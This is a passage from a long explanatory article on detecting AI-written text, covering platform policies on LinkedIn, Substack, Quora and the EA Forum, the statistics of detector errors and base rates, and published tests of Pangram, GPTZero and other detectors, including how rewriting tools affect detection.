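Of the three sites, only LessWrong rejects text because of a score. Quora, the question-and-answer site, seems to do something similar on a much larger scale. According to TBPN Digest, a machine-made summary and so a weak source, Quora is a major customer of Pangram. It reportedly runs most submissions through Pangram's detector to enforce a ban on AI text. Authors can at least see that their text was rejected, and can complain or rewrite it.

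Earlier in 2026, LinkedIn instead began leaving generic posts up but showing them to fewer people. It said its system for recognising them was 94% accurate. The Next Web pointed out that LinkedIn had published nothing on false positives, so nobody outside the company knows how many legitimate posts it wrongly demotes. LinkedIn says it still welcomes AI-assisted posts if they contain original ideas or start a worthwhile conversation. It is therefore trying to judge a post's quality, with AI use as a clue, so a dull post that a person wrote unaided could presumably be demoted too.

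On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the options on each post. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that slop is hard to define and that the clicks would help the company tune its models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). The feature would also let authors know when a post sounds "inauthentic", which gives them more warning than demotion usually does. But a click shows only that a reader disliked a post or thought a model wrote it, and readers can be wrong or have a grudge against the author.

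Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that people clicked the button more than a million times in its first two weeks. According to Srinivasan, views of posts LinkedIn classes as slop had fallen by 40% compared with a few weeks earlier. TechSpot notes that the 40% figure covers only posts LinkedIn had already classified, and doesn't show whether people are publishing less AI text. The figure could also overstate the improvement if authors learn to write prompts that get past the classifier, because readers would then see slop that LinkedIn doesn't count.

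Letting each reader choose whether to hide AI-written posts would avoid much of the dispute on the EA Forum. Laing could hide them, and readers who care only about the argument could leave them visible. The moderators said in July that they were considering such a setting. The labels alone saved less time than they could have, because they didn't appear in the full list of new posts. One daily reader, faced with 15 to 20 new posts a day, complained of repeatedly opening posts from brand-new accounts only to find that a model had written most of them. This reader wanted the moderators to delete such posts, or at least show the label in the list.

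None of the large text platforms whose plans are clear seems to offer a switch of this kind. Substack's scan works on one text at a time and doesn't change the feed. LinkedIn's July changes let members report a post, but LinkedIn decides which posts to demote for everyone. Reddit has no plans to act against AI-written text as such, and Quora's reported ban gives readers no choice. In November, Egbon (2026) found in *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* that some social media sites have tools for filtering slop out of a feed, while others take "some dedicated effort". That guide covers all kinds of slop and spam, though, and a tool that hides generated pictures or muted accounts may not recognise a generated essay.

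A reader's filter setting could use the EA Forum's bands as cut-offs. A reader could then hide only the posts that are almost entirely AI-written, which is a rough but understandable choice. A single switch would leave that choice to the company and bring back the arguments that LessWrong had with Nanda. Authors would also have more reason to dispute a label or evade the detector if the label lost them readers.

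### Browser tools that label other sites' feeds

Readers can also scan posts themselves. In about May 2026 Pangram launched a Chrome extension that scans social media posts as the user scrolls and flags those it classifies as AI-written. A 404 Media reporter who had written about the strain of constantly judging whether text came from a model installed it to compare its verdicts with their own, and 404 Media reports that they went on using it for months. GPTZero, a competing detection company, has a similar tool called AI Vision.

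Such a tool bypasses most of the protections that the platforms built in. On Substack an author can disable scanning and remove a mistaken result, but a reader can still use an extension or paste the text into a detector's website. The author doesn't learn of the flag and has no moderator to appeal to. Smiley's complaint about sending text to Pangram also applies, since the detector has to receive the post to score it. But an extension affects only the people who install it and can't change what a platform recommends to anyone else.

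*AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports statistics from extension scans that Pangram's users agreed to share anonymously. Pangram flagged one in four long posts across social media. On LinkedIn, it flagged more than 40% of long posts and about 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated, and nearly two-thirds of everything it flagged came from LinkedIn. On both Reddit and LinkedIn, comments were much less likely to be AI-generated than posts. Pangram also found that people are more willing to use AI to write for them in professional settings under their real names than on casual or anonymous sites, so a verified name may be a poor guide to whether that person wrote the text.

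GPTZero got a very similar number for LinkedIn. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that AI Vision had scanned 43 million social media posts since mid-July and flagged over 18% of them, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. The agreement between two companies' detectors is some evidence that the share is high. But both companies sell detection and benefit from a large number. Their users are also an unusual group, because people who install a slop detector probably see a lot of slop in their feeds, and the scans count the posts that appear in front of those users, which needn't resemble what everybody publishes. LinkedIn disputes the detection firms' estimates, according to Shibu (2026), in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*

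### Why platforms hold back

A platform that hid AI-written text would hide much of its content. If the detection firms are right, a LinkedIn member who filtered out flagged posts would lose about two in five long posts, including some by recruiters, customers and colleagues whom the member joined the site to follow. The people who write those posts are LinkedIn's customers too. Wu and colleagues found that AI writing is associated with greater engagement on social media, which suggests that some of these posts attract more attention than the ones they replace. A site that sells advertising has an interest in that extra attention.

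Platforms have also built and promoted tools that write such posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, notes that companies encourage their users to use AI while trying to limit the results. LinkedIn offered an "enhance your post" feature that rewrote members' drafts. TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026) reports that spending on AI helped increase LinkedIn's subscription and advertising revenue, but that its writing tools brought a wave of poor posts. In July LinkedIn replaced the feature with one that proofreads a post without changing the member's voice. Under LessWrong's definitions, the rewritten drafts would belong in a block, but the proofread posts would not.

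Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving in the opposite direction. In July it released a model for making images and previewed another for video, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that these would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its platforms. A company that expects AI-generated material to keep people scrolling has little reason to let them filter it out. Snapchat took a middle position. It stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed but exempted videos that users had edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools, which carry a notice instead. These examples concern pictures and video, but a site that sells a writing assistant has the same reason to be lenient with text the assistant produces.

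Doing nothing can also be expensive. Digg, a relaunched link-sharing site, shut its app in March 2026 and laid off staff after automated accounts overran it, starting within hours of its test launch. Substack has a stronger commercial reason to detect AI text than a site funded by advertising, because its subscribers pay to read a particular writer and may well cancel if they find out that a chatbot wrote the newsletter. Racket News, itself a Substack newsletter, observes that the company's business was always a bet on the appeal of the human voice. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Best as warning that platforms that reward fakeness will start a race to the bottom.

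Substack also depends on writers like Collier, who use AI, have their own subscribers and could move their newsletters elsewhere. Beehiiv, a competitor, allows AI if the result keeps the creator's "original voice". Substack's scan gives worried subscribers something to use without driving many of those writers away, because readers must request it, authors can switch it off and it doesn't affect recommendations.

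## What a detector's score can prove

The labels, rejections and scans on these platforms all start from a score that software computes from the finished text. Although the score is for a single essay or post, its meaning also depends on the texts the developers trained the software on and on how common AI writing is where it appeared.

### How software scores a text

Early detectors measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The software runs a model over the text and records the probability it gave to each piece that came next. After "she poured herself a cup of", the word "coffee" gets a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. Models write by choosing likely pieces, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Emi and Spero (2024) report in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that the first version of GPTZero also used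 burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies within a text. DetectGPT, an academic method, rewords a text slightly many times and checks whether the original is much more probable than the variants, as a model's own output usually is.

Human writing can also be predictable. Perplexity detectors label the Declaration of Independence as AI-written because it was in the models' training data. People writing in a second language may keep to common words and familiar constructions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of English essays by non-native speakers. This cut the average false-positive rate of seven detectors by about four-fifths, even though a model had now edited the essays.

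Most current commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks that learn to tell human from AI text using labelled examples. To build theirs, Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram, say they collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, then had language models write a "mirror" of some of them. The mirror of a restaurant review, for example, was a review of the same restaurant with the same star rating and about the same length, so the classifier couldn't succeed by relying on differences in topic or length. The team also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

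Adding more random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 for each type of writing. The team then ran the half-trained classifier over the remaining human documents, picked out the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, had models write mirrors of them, and trained it again on both. By the company's own count, repeating this cut the false positive rate on documents it had set aside from 2.29% to 0.02%.

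A general-purpose chatbot can now do the same job without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and asked them to list telling features, quote them, and estimate how much of the prose came from AI. The best models matched the latest detector from Pangram, where one of the paper's authors works. Unlike a classifier, these models also give reasons, which an accused author can dispute. But the reasons can be poor. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before 2022. When it argued this about texts in which AI had written up people's ideas, it usually misjudged the prose.

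### The error that overlap makes unavoidable

No detector can tell whether a person or a model wrote a text that both are likely to write. To see how much error this causes, suppose an exam question has only four possible answers, half of the submitted answers come from people and half from a model, and the detector's developer knows exactly how often each source gives each answer.

| Answer | How often people give it | How often the model gives it |
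|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 40% |

The best possible rule attributes A and B to people and C and D to the model. It misclassifies the 30% of people who answer C or D and the 30% of the model's answers that are A or B, so its average error is 30%. Attributing any of the four answers to the other source would increase that error.

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two sources are. To find it, take the group of texts on which they differ most and subtract one source's probability of producing a text in that group from the other's. Here the group is C and D, which the model produces 70% of the time and people 30%, so the distance is 0.4. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. When both sources are equally common, it fixes the smallest average error that any detector can achieve:

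smallest average error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

In the example this gives ½ × 0.6, or 30%, as before. Schnell derives the formula for all possible texts in the same way. For each text, the ideal detector chooses the likelier source, so it is wrong whenever the less likely one wrote the text. That text's share of the error is the smaller of its two probabilities, halved because each source supplies half the texts. The smaller figures in the table are 10%, 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to the 60% overlap.

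A detector could avoid all errors only if no text could come from both sources, but a person or an AI could write "Thank you for your email". For longer texts, the unavoidable error may be tiny. There are too many possible texts to calculate the distance between the two sources for real writing, but a detector's error rates give a minimum for it. If a detector makes few errors of either kind, the two sources can't overlap much. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) claims a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. If those figures are right, the distance between the human and AI texts tested is at least 0.996, and overlap hardly limits detection on texts like those.

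### Better models against longer texts

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argued that the total variation distance between AI and human text will shrink. They measured a detector by the chance that it scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, where guessing gives 50%. They showed that no detector can do better than 68% when the distance is 0.2. A detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones needs a distance of at least 0.89.

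These bounds are mathematical results, but the prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that more advanced models imitate human text more closely and so reduce the distance. The team tested this assumption on a small artificial language and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they replaced every word-piece with one of five codes. The larger models came closer to the human text in both tests, although the team acknowledges that the distance is extremely hard to estimate for real text.

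GPT-2 was trained only to imitate existing text by continuing it. Today's chatbots are also adjusted to raters' preferences, which may well move their prose away from ordinary human writing. Recent results suggest that their prose remains distinctive. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models would hardly be so recognisable if their default style were merging with everyone else's. But someone could still train a model to imitate one particular writer, and the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues also covers that case.

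Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but pointed out that it applies to a single sample, and a detector often has more than one. If the same unknown source answers the exam question twice, the smallest average error falls from 30% to 25%, and with three answers it is about 20%. If the sources differ at all, the error approaches zero as samples accumulate. The number of samples needed grows with one over the square of the distance. It is on the order of a hundred at a distance of 0.1 and four times as many at 0.05, and both figures are multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required.

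The team had in mind a Twitter account suspected of being a bot, since anyone can collect its posts. They also tested the idea on news and Wikipedia text. A simple classifier that saw two samples from the same source ranked AI text above human text 97% of the time, up from 73% with one sample.

The basic result assumes that the samples are independent and that one source wrote them all. Chakraborty and colleagues relaxed the first assumption and found that a detector needs more text if the sentences depend on each other, as sentences on one topic do. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) adds that parts of a model's output may be indistinguishable from human writing, and that the more of these parts there are, the more text a detector needs.

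Assuming a single source is harder to defend on a platform, where someone may write some posts unaided and have a model draft the rest. Pooling all the posts would then show that a model was involved somewhere, but not which post to label. Pooling also doesn't help when a newcomer has posted only one 40-word comment.

### Many kinds of human writing

Both arguments treat human writing as one source with fixed probabilities. Schnell objects that no such source exists, because a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth draft of a paragraph write very differently. Machine writing isn't one source either, since it changes with the model, the prompt and later editing. A detector's success at separating one kind of human text from one kind of AI text is therefore weak evidence that it can separate pairs nobody has tested.

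*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors scoring almost as well as the best on standard benchmarks failed on other kinds of text and on other models' output, because they had learned quirks of the benchmark. Even a strong detector's errors vary by genre. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3* that the detector wrongly flagged 0.49% of poems but 0.01% of long creative prose, and warn that bullet points, manuals and templated writing are also prone to false flags. An error rate therefore describes a detector's performance on a particular collection of texts, and an average rate can understate the risk of a false flag for poetry.

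*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) calculates how such variety could limit a detector. A detector has to treat similar sources similarly. If it flags 80% of a model's essays, it must flag at least 75% of the essays of a student whose writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the model's. If one student in ten writes like that, at least 7.5% of all honest essays get flagged. If the university requires that no student face more than a 1% risk of a false flag, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

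The inequality is sound, but the numbers are illustrative, and Garland says nobody has measured the real ones. To show that they are plausible, Garland cites the detectors of 2023, which flagged many essays by non-native speakers. But a weak detector can make mistakes even when human and AI text are very different, because it ignores evidence that a better one would use. Emi and Spero reported that their detector falsely flagged only 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates learning English and caught nearly all the AI text in their tests. If these results hold, Garland's inequality implies that the essays, taken together, are very different from a model's output. A few students could still write much like a model, since a group average can hide them.

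### From a flag to a probability

A false-positive rate is the chance that a detector flags a human-written text. Someone looking at a flagged post wants to know the reverse, the chance that a flagged text is human-written. That chance depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written text in the collection.

If 20% of one million posts are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of AI-written posts flags 180,000 of the 200,000. At a false-positive rate of 3.8%, it also flags 30,400 of the 800,000 human posts, so about 86% of its flags are correct. The other rows are calculated the same way.

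| Share of posts that are AI-written | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8% | 180,000 | 30,400 | about 86% |
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 180,000 | 80 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 9,000 | 37,620 | about 19% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 99 | about 99% |

Both error rates are realistic. The higher one is close to Open Pangram's 4.5% on English pages from before 2022. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 pages that Visokay and colleagues tested from the same period. The same people can therefore be right to trust one detector's flags and ignore another's, even though both catch most AI text.

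The right base rate is often unclear. For a forum that scans every post, as the EA Forum does, it is the share of all posts that are AI-written. A Substack reader probably scans posts that already seem suspicious, and if those suspicions are better than chance, a flag on such a post is more likely to be correct. For an essay from 2015, the base rate is practically zero, so a flag would almost certainly be false however good the detector is.

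The same calculation applies to texts the detector doesn't flag, which matters for anyone selling a "human-written" badge. If 20% of the posts are AI-written and the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, the detector misses 20,000 AI posts, about 2.4% of everything it leaves unflagged. If half the posts are AI-written, that share rises to about 9%.

A user can also raise the false-positive rate without noticing. Many detectors have a "mixed" category between human and AI, and some attach a confidence level to each result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT existed. The false-positive rate was very low when only confident "AI" verdicts counted, but about ten times higher when mixed and less confident results counted too. A company's advertised false-positive rate can therefore be accurate but not apply to a site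 that labels posts "partly AI-written".

### One writer, 200 posts

A low error rate per post can still add up for someone who posts often. If each post has a 1% chance of a false flag, a person who publishes 200 posts a year and never uses a model has about an 87% chance of at least one false flag that year (1 − 0.99^200). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 2%, which would still affect roughly 200 people on a site with 10,000 such writers.

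This calculation wrongly assumes that the detector's errors on a writer's posts are independent. A writer's posts share vocabulary, subject and phrasing, so a person whose style sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again. In the extreme case, a 1% error rate could mean that the detector flags every post by one honest writer in a hundred and none by the other 99. Then only 1% of writers would ever get a false flag, rather than 87%, but each of them would get 200.

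The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so the 87% figure overstates how many people would be affected and doesn't show how badly some of them would fare. Repeated flags also prove less than they seem to. If a moderator sees ten flagged posts from one account, a single unusual writing style could have caused ten false flags. Chakraborty and colleagues' pooling has the same weakness if the account's owner writes differently from the people whose texts trained the detector.

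### What "98% AI" means

Companies use percentages to report different quantities. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) defines the company's percentage as the share of a document that contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, so 30% of a ten-page paper is about three pages. Pangram reports the detector's confidence level separately. A year earlier, Spero (2025) told teachers in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that 99% meant 99% confidence that a model had generated some of the text. Anyone comparing an old Pangram report with a new one could easily miss the change.

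GPTZero's percentage is the model's confidence in its classification of the whole text. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* warns that "6% AI" doesn't mean that 6% of the document contains AI. Winston AI's "Human Score" instead estimates how closely a document resembles verified human writing, according to its *How do we interpret the results from an AI text scan?*

Pangram's programming interface also returns a score between 0 and 1 for the degree of AI involvement. The score is based on *EditLens*, a method for estimating how heavily a model has edited a text. Masrour and colleagues count scores up to 0.25 as human and scores from 0.75 as AI, with two grades of assistance in between. On that scale, 0.98 means that AI involvement was almost total. It does not measure how sure the detector is.

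"98% AI" on an essay might mean that nearly all of it looks machine-written, or that the detector is nearly certain that AI wrote all of it. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer complains that many people take Pangram's "100% AI" for complete certainty.

Even a percentage meant as a probability depends on the texts the company used to calibrate it. Suppose a score of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, was exactly right for a test set in which half the texts were AI-written. On a site where only 1% of posts are AI-written, the same evidence gives a probability of about 33%, and where 20% are, about 92%. A reader can make this correction only if the company publishes the share of AI-written texts in its test set and the reader knows the share on the site.

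What a score means also depends on how the detector defines AI writing. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. Two detectors with different definitions can disagree about a lightly edited essay even if both work correctly.

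Most detectors also judge only the wording. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge the origin of the ideas separately, which might catch a student who rewords a chatbot's argument. The results so far depend heavily on the model. In a small sample of texts where people had written up a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 30% of the time.

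A score of 98% from a detector with a very low false-positive rate is strong evidence that a model shaped the wording of a long text in ordinary prose, unless AI writing is rare where the text appeared. It is much weaker evidence about a poem, a list or a short comment. The score can't show who used the model, whether the rules allowed it, or whether the author checked the result. Emi and Spero, who sell such scores, strongly discourage using their classifier as the sole basis for judging academic integrity. Records of the writing process and conversations with the author can supply some of the missing evidence.

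A detector's percentage would leave out much of how Schnell's own article was written. GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested early structures and titles and drafted parts of the article. Schnell then rewrote most sections, corrected mathematical errors, and accepted full responsibility for the result. A detector might find traces of the model in the final wording, but readers know the rest only because Schnell disclosed it.

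## How accurate AI detectors are

To measure a detector's errors, testers need texts of known origin. Human text is easy to find, because almost anything published before ChatGPT will do. Testers have to produce the AI text themselves, and the test results depend on the model, the prompt and any later editing. So testers can measure quite precisely how often a detector wrongly flags writing from before 2022, but they know much less about how often it misses the AI text that people actually post.

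### Commercial tools and free ones

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020. Half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and customer reviews. They then had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each passage with similar content and length. In the table, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag, and the last column gives the lowest and highest miss rates among the four models.

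| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The free detector is a classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, an old model. It misses very little AI text because it flags nearly everything as AI. Originality.ai missed more than a third of the passages by Claude Opus 4 but under 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a single miss rate would not describe it well. Half of this test is easier than judging a recent blog post because it uses old novels.

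Other free detectors have instead failed to recognize AI-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested four of them, including Binoculars, on scientific abstracts that 23 versions of language models had rewritten. The detectors missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested Binoculars and a similar tool on government prose that 2026 models had rewritten in a stereotypical chatbot style. Given one human text and one AI text, the tools rated the AI text as more likely to be AI-written less than 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

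### What zero errors can prove

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words. The passages were written before ChatGPT by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, about a tenth of the fiction tested. Yet The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that in the Guild's own test, Originality.ai and Pangram reliably recognised human texts, while some other tools got every text wrong.

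Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, which is very likely if Pangram's claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 is right but also possible with a much worse detector. A detector with a true rate of 0.6%, 60 times Pangram's claim, would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors (0.994^495). The result therefore only makes rates above 0.6% unlikely. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of error-free texts, so supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 texts without an error.

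The 0.6% limit may be too low, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author, and errors on one writer's texts aren't independent. Counting each of the 99 authors only once raises the limit to about 3%.

Larger tests have narrowed the range of plausible error rates for Pangram. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* (2026), a lecturer ran it on 278 old reading responses from a university course, and other teams have tested it on thousands of texts. The last column of the table gives the true error rate at which a result as good as the one observed would occur only one time in 20, if the texts were independent.

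| Test | Human texts | Flagged by Pangram | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* | 278 student responses | 0 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by known authors | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0 | 0.15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 | 0.09% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | 0 | 0.03% |
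| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |

The two largest tests used Pangram 4 and 4.1. Together they found two false flags in 29,787 texts, slightly better than 1 in 10,000, so the claim is now believable for ordinary web pages and prose. However, Desai and colleagues left out human texts whose origin they doubted, and one of the researchers works for Pangram.

Other evaluations have found higher error rates. Straight Arrow News' *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* reports that Pangram claimed the same 1 in 10,000 for its earlier version 3.3, but *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) cites an evaluation of that version on 566,745 texts that found 4 in 10,000. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.3% of the people who applied to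 university before ChatGPT. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the error rate per essay must have been at least roughly 0.06%. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of the applicants, counting only its most confident verdicts.

These rates are all low, and the differences between them hardly matter to a reader who scans one newsletter. They matter more to an admissions office with 50,000 applicants, where 0.3% would be 150 people.

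### Flags on recent abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran the abstracts of 642 published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology through Pangram and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%.

Nobody knows whether the recent abstracts are free of AI text, so the team does not call these flags false positives. Most of the flags are probably correct. The same detectors made no errors on the 306 older abstracts, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 1%. Researchers' prose would have had to change a great deal in ten years to raise that rate to 15%. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models were used in writing at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

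The share of abstracts flagged also varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher scores, and they warn that detectors may be unfair to the humanities. But they analyzed the original abstracts and the models' rewrites together, so the pattern may reflect how models write. Pangram also flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it should have flagged some if theologians' vocabulary were causing false positives.

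### Text that a model edited

Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When Gemini instead wrote a new abstract from the full article, Pangram missed fewer than 3% and GPTZero about 15%.

The team argues that flags on the improved abstracts punish honest researchers, since the ideas are their own and many institutions allow polishing. But the prompt was for general rewriting, not only grammar corrections. A detector that flags the result is correct that much of the wording came from AI, even where institutions allow that help.

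Error rates vary widely with the definition of AI-written text. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on texts with human ideas and AI prose, some of which a model had barely changed. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81% of them, and ProseLens, a specialised detector, in 48%. Many people would consider much of the missed text human-written.

Detectors are more accurate when a person takes ideas from a model but writes the sentences without its help. In a small sample of stories made this way, Pangram classified 96% as human-written. A student who gets an argument from a chatbot and writes it up unaided would therefore usually not be flagged.

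### Newer models and other languages

Detectors catch nearly all unedited AI text generated from a simple prompt. Epoch AI generated 297 passages this way, and each detector it tested missed two or fewer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. On a much larger and more varied collection, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, but its 3% miss rate is about nine times the rate the company reported for Pangram 4.

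Detectors miss more AI-written text when it is less typical of a chatbot. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with each detector missing about a quarter of it or more. These figures count a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6%. Accuracy also depends on language. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI-written texts in a set of languages other than English, while the free Open Pangram caught 36%.

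A new model can also make an existing detector obsolete. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on these rewrites and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of the rewrites by that company's next model. But detection fell to 27% when OpenAI moved to GPT-5, and from over 99% to 3.8% when Meta released Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. Both models had vocabularies unusually different from their predecessors'.

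Retraining on every new model helps but doesn't solve the problem. The team ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each version. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged under 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram had the same weakness. Its version 3.3.2, which flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Epoch AI tested that version in June, two months before Muse-Glimmer came out, so Pangram's developers cannot have trained it on the new model's text. Version 4 may have fixed this, but it could still miss text from the next unusual model. A platform that relies on a detector won't notice the missed posts in its own data, since they look the same as human ones.

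### Rewriting tools

Jabarian and Imas also ran their AI passages through a commercial "humanising" service. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. When Karr and colleagues used a different service, both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI rewrites.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial rewriting tools on 33 AI-written texts, using seven commercial detectors. The average probability of human authorship that the detectors assigned ranged from 13% to 96% across the tools. The lowest-scoring tool came from the service that had evaded Pangram and GPTZero in Karr and colleagues' test. The two teams used different texts and detectors, and the companies may have updated the tools or detectors between the tests. A success rate for rewriting therefore applies only to a particular tool and detector at a particular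 time.

The team mainly wanted to know whether rewording changed the facts. They wrote a program that picked out numbers, names and quoted phrases in each source text and looked for them in the rewrite. Of the 33 sources, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each tool changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 sources.

The tools changed quoted phrases most often, and none kept more than four of the 15 word for word. Nine of the 15 were phrases such as sample sentences for a letter, where a change does little harm, but the other six were statements by named people. The tools altered numbers or names in between 11% and 58% of the documents that contained any. The sample is small, and the team used AI systems rather than people to check the program. Still, the problem is common enough that an editor who suspects rewriting would benefit from checking quotations and figures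 against their sources. The check is useful even if the suspicion is mistaken, because a wrong figure is a problem whoever wrote the sentence.

How well a tool evaded detectors didn't reliably indicate how accurate its rewrites were. A writer can't assume that a rewrite is faithful just because detectors still recognise it as AI text.

### Short texts

Short comments give detectors little text to analyze. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages of under 50 words, 160 written by people and 160 by each model. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. Pangram wrongly flagged no human passages in most genres and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, which may be a single review because the group was so small. It missed few AI passages, except for news snippets by two of the models. GPTZero missed considerably more.

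Those results are surprisingly good, but the researchers had models imitate particular reviews and articles, so even the short passages had some specific content. We can't infer much from the results about a reply such as "Great point, thanks for sharing". Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words.

### Writers with a second language

The best-known result against detectors comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues on essays by non-native English speakers. Schnell reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the 91 essays, which were written for TOEFL, a test of English. Of these essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*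 (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them, which again suggests that plain wording is the cause.

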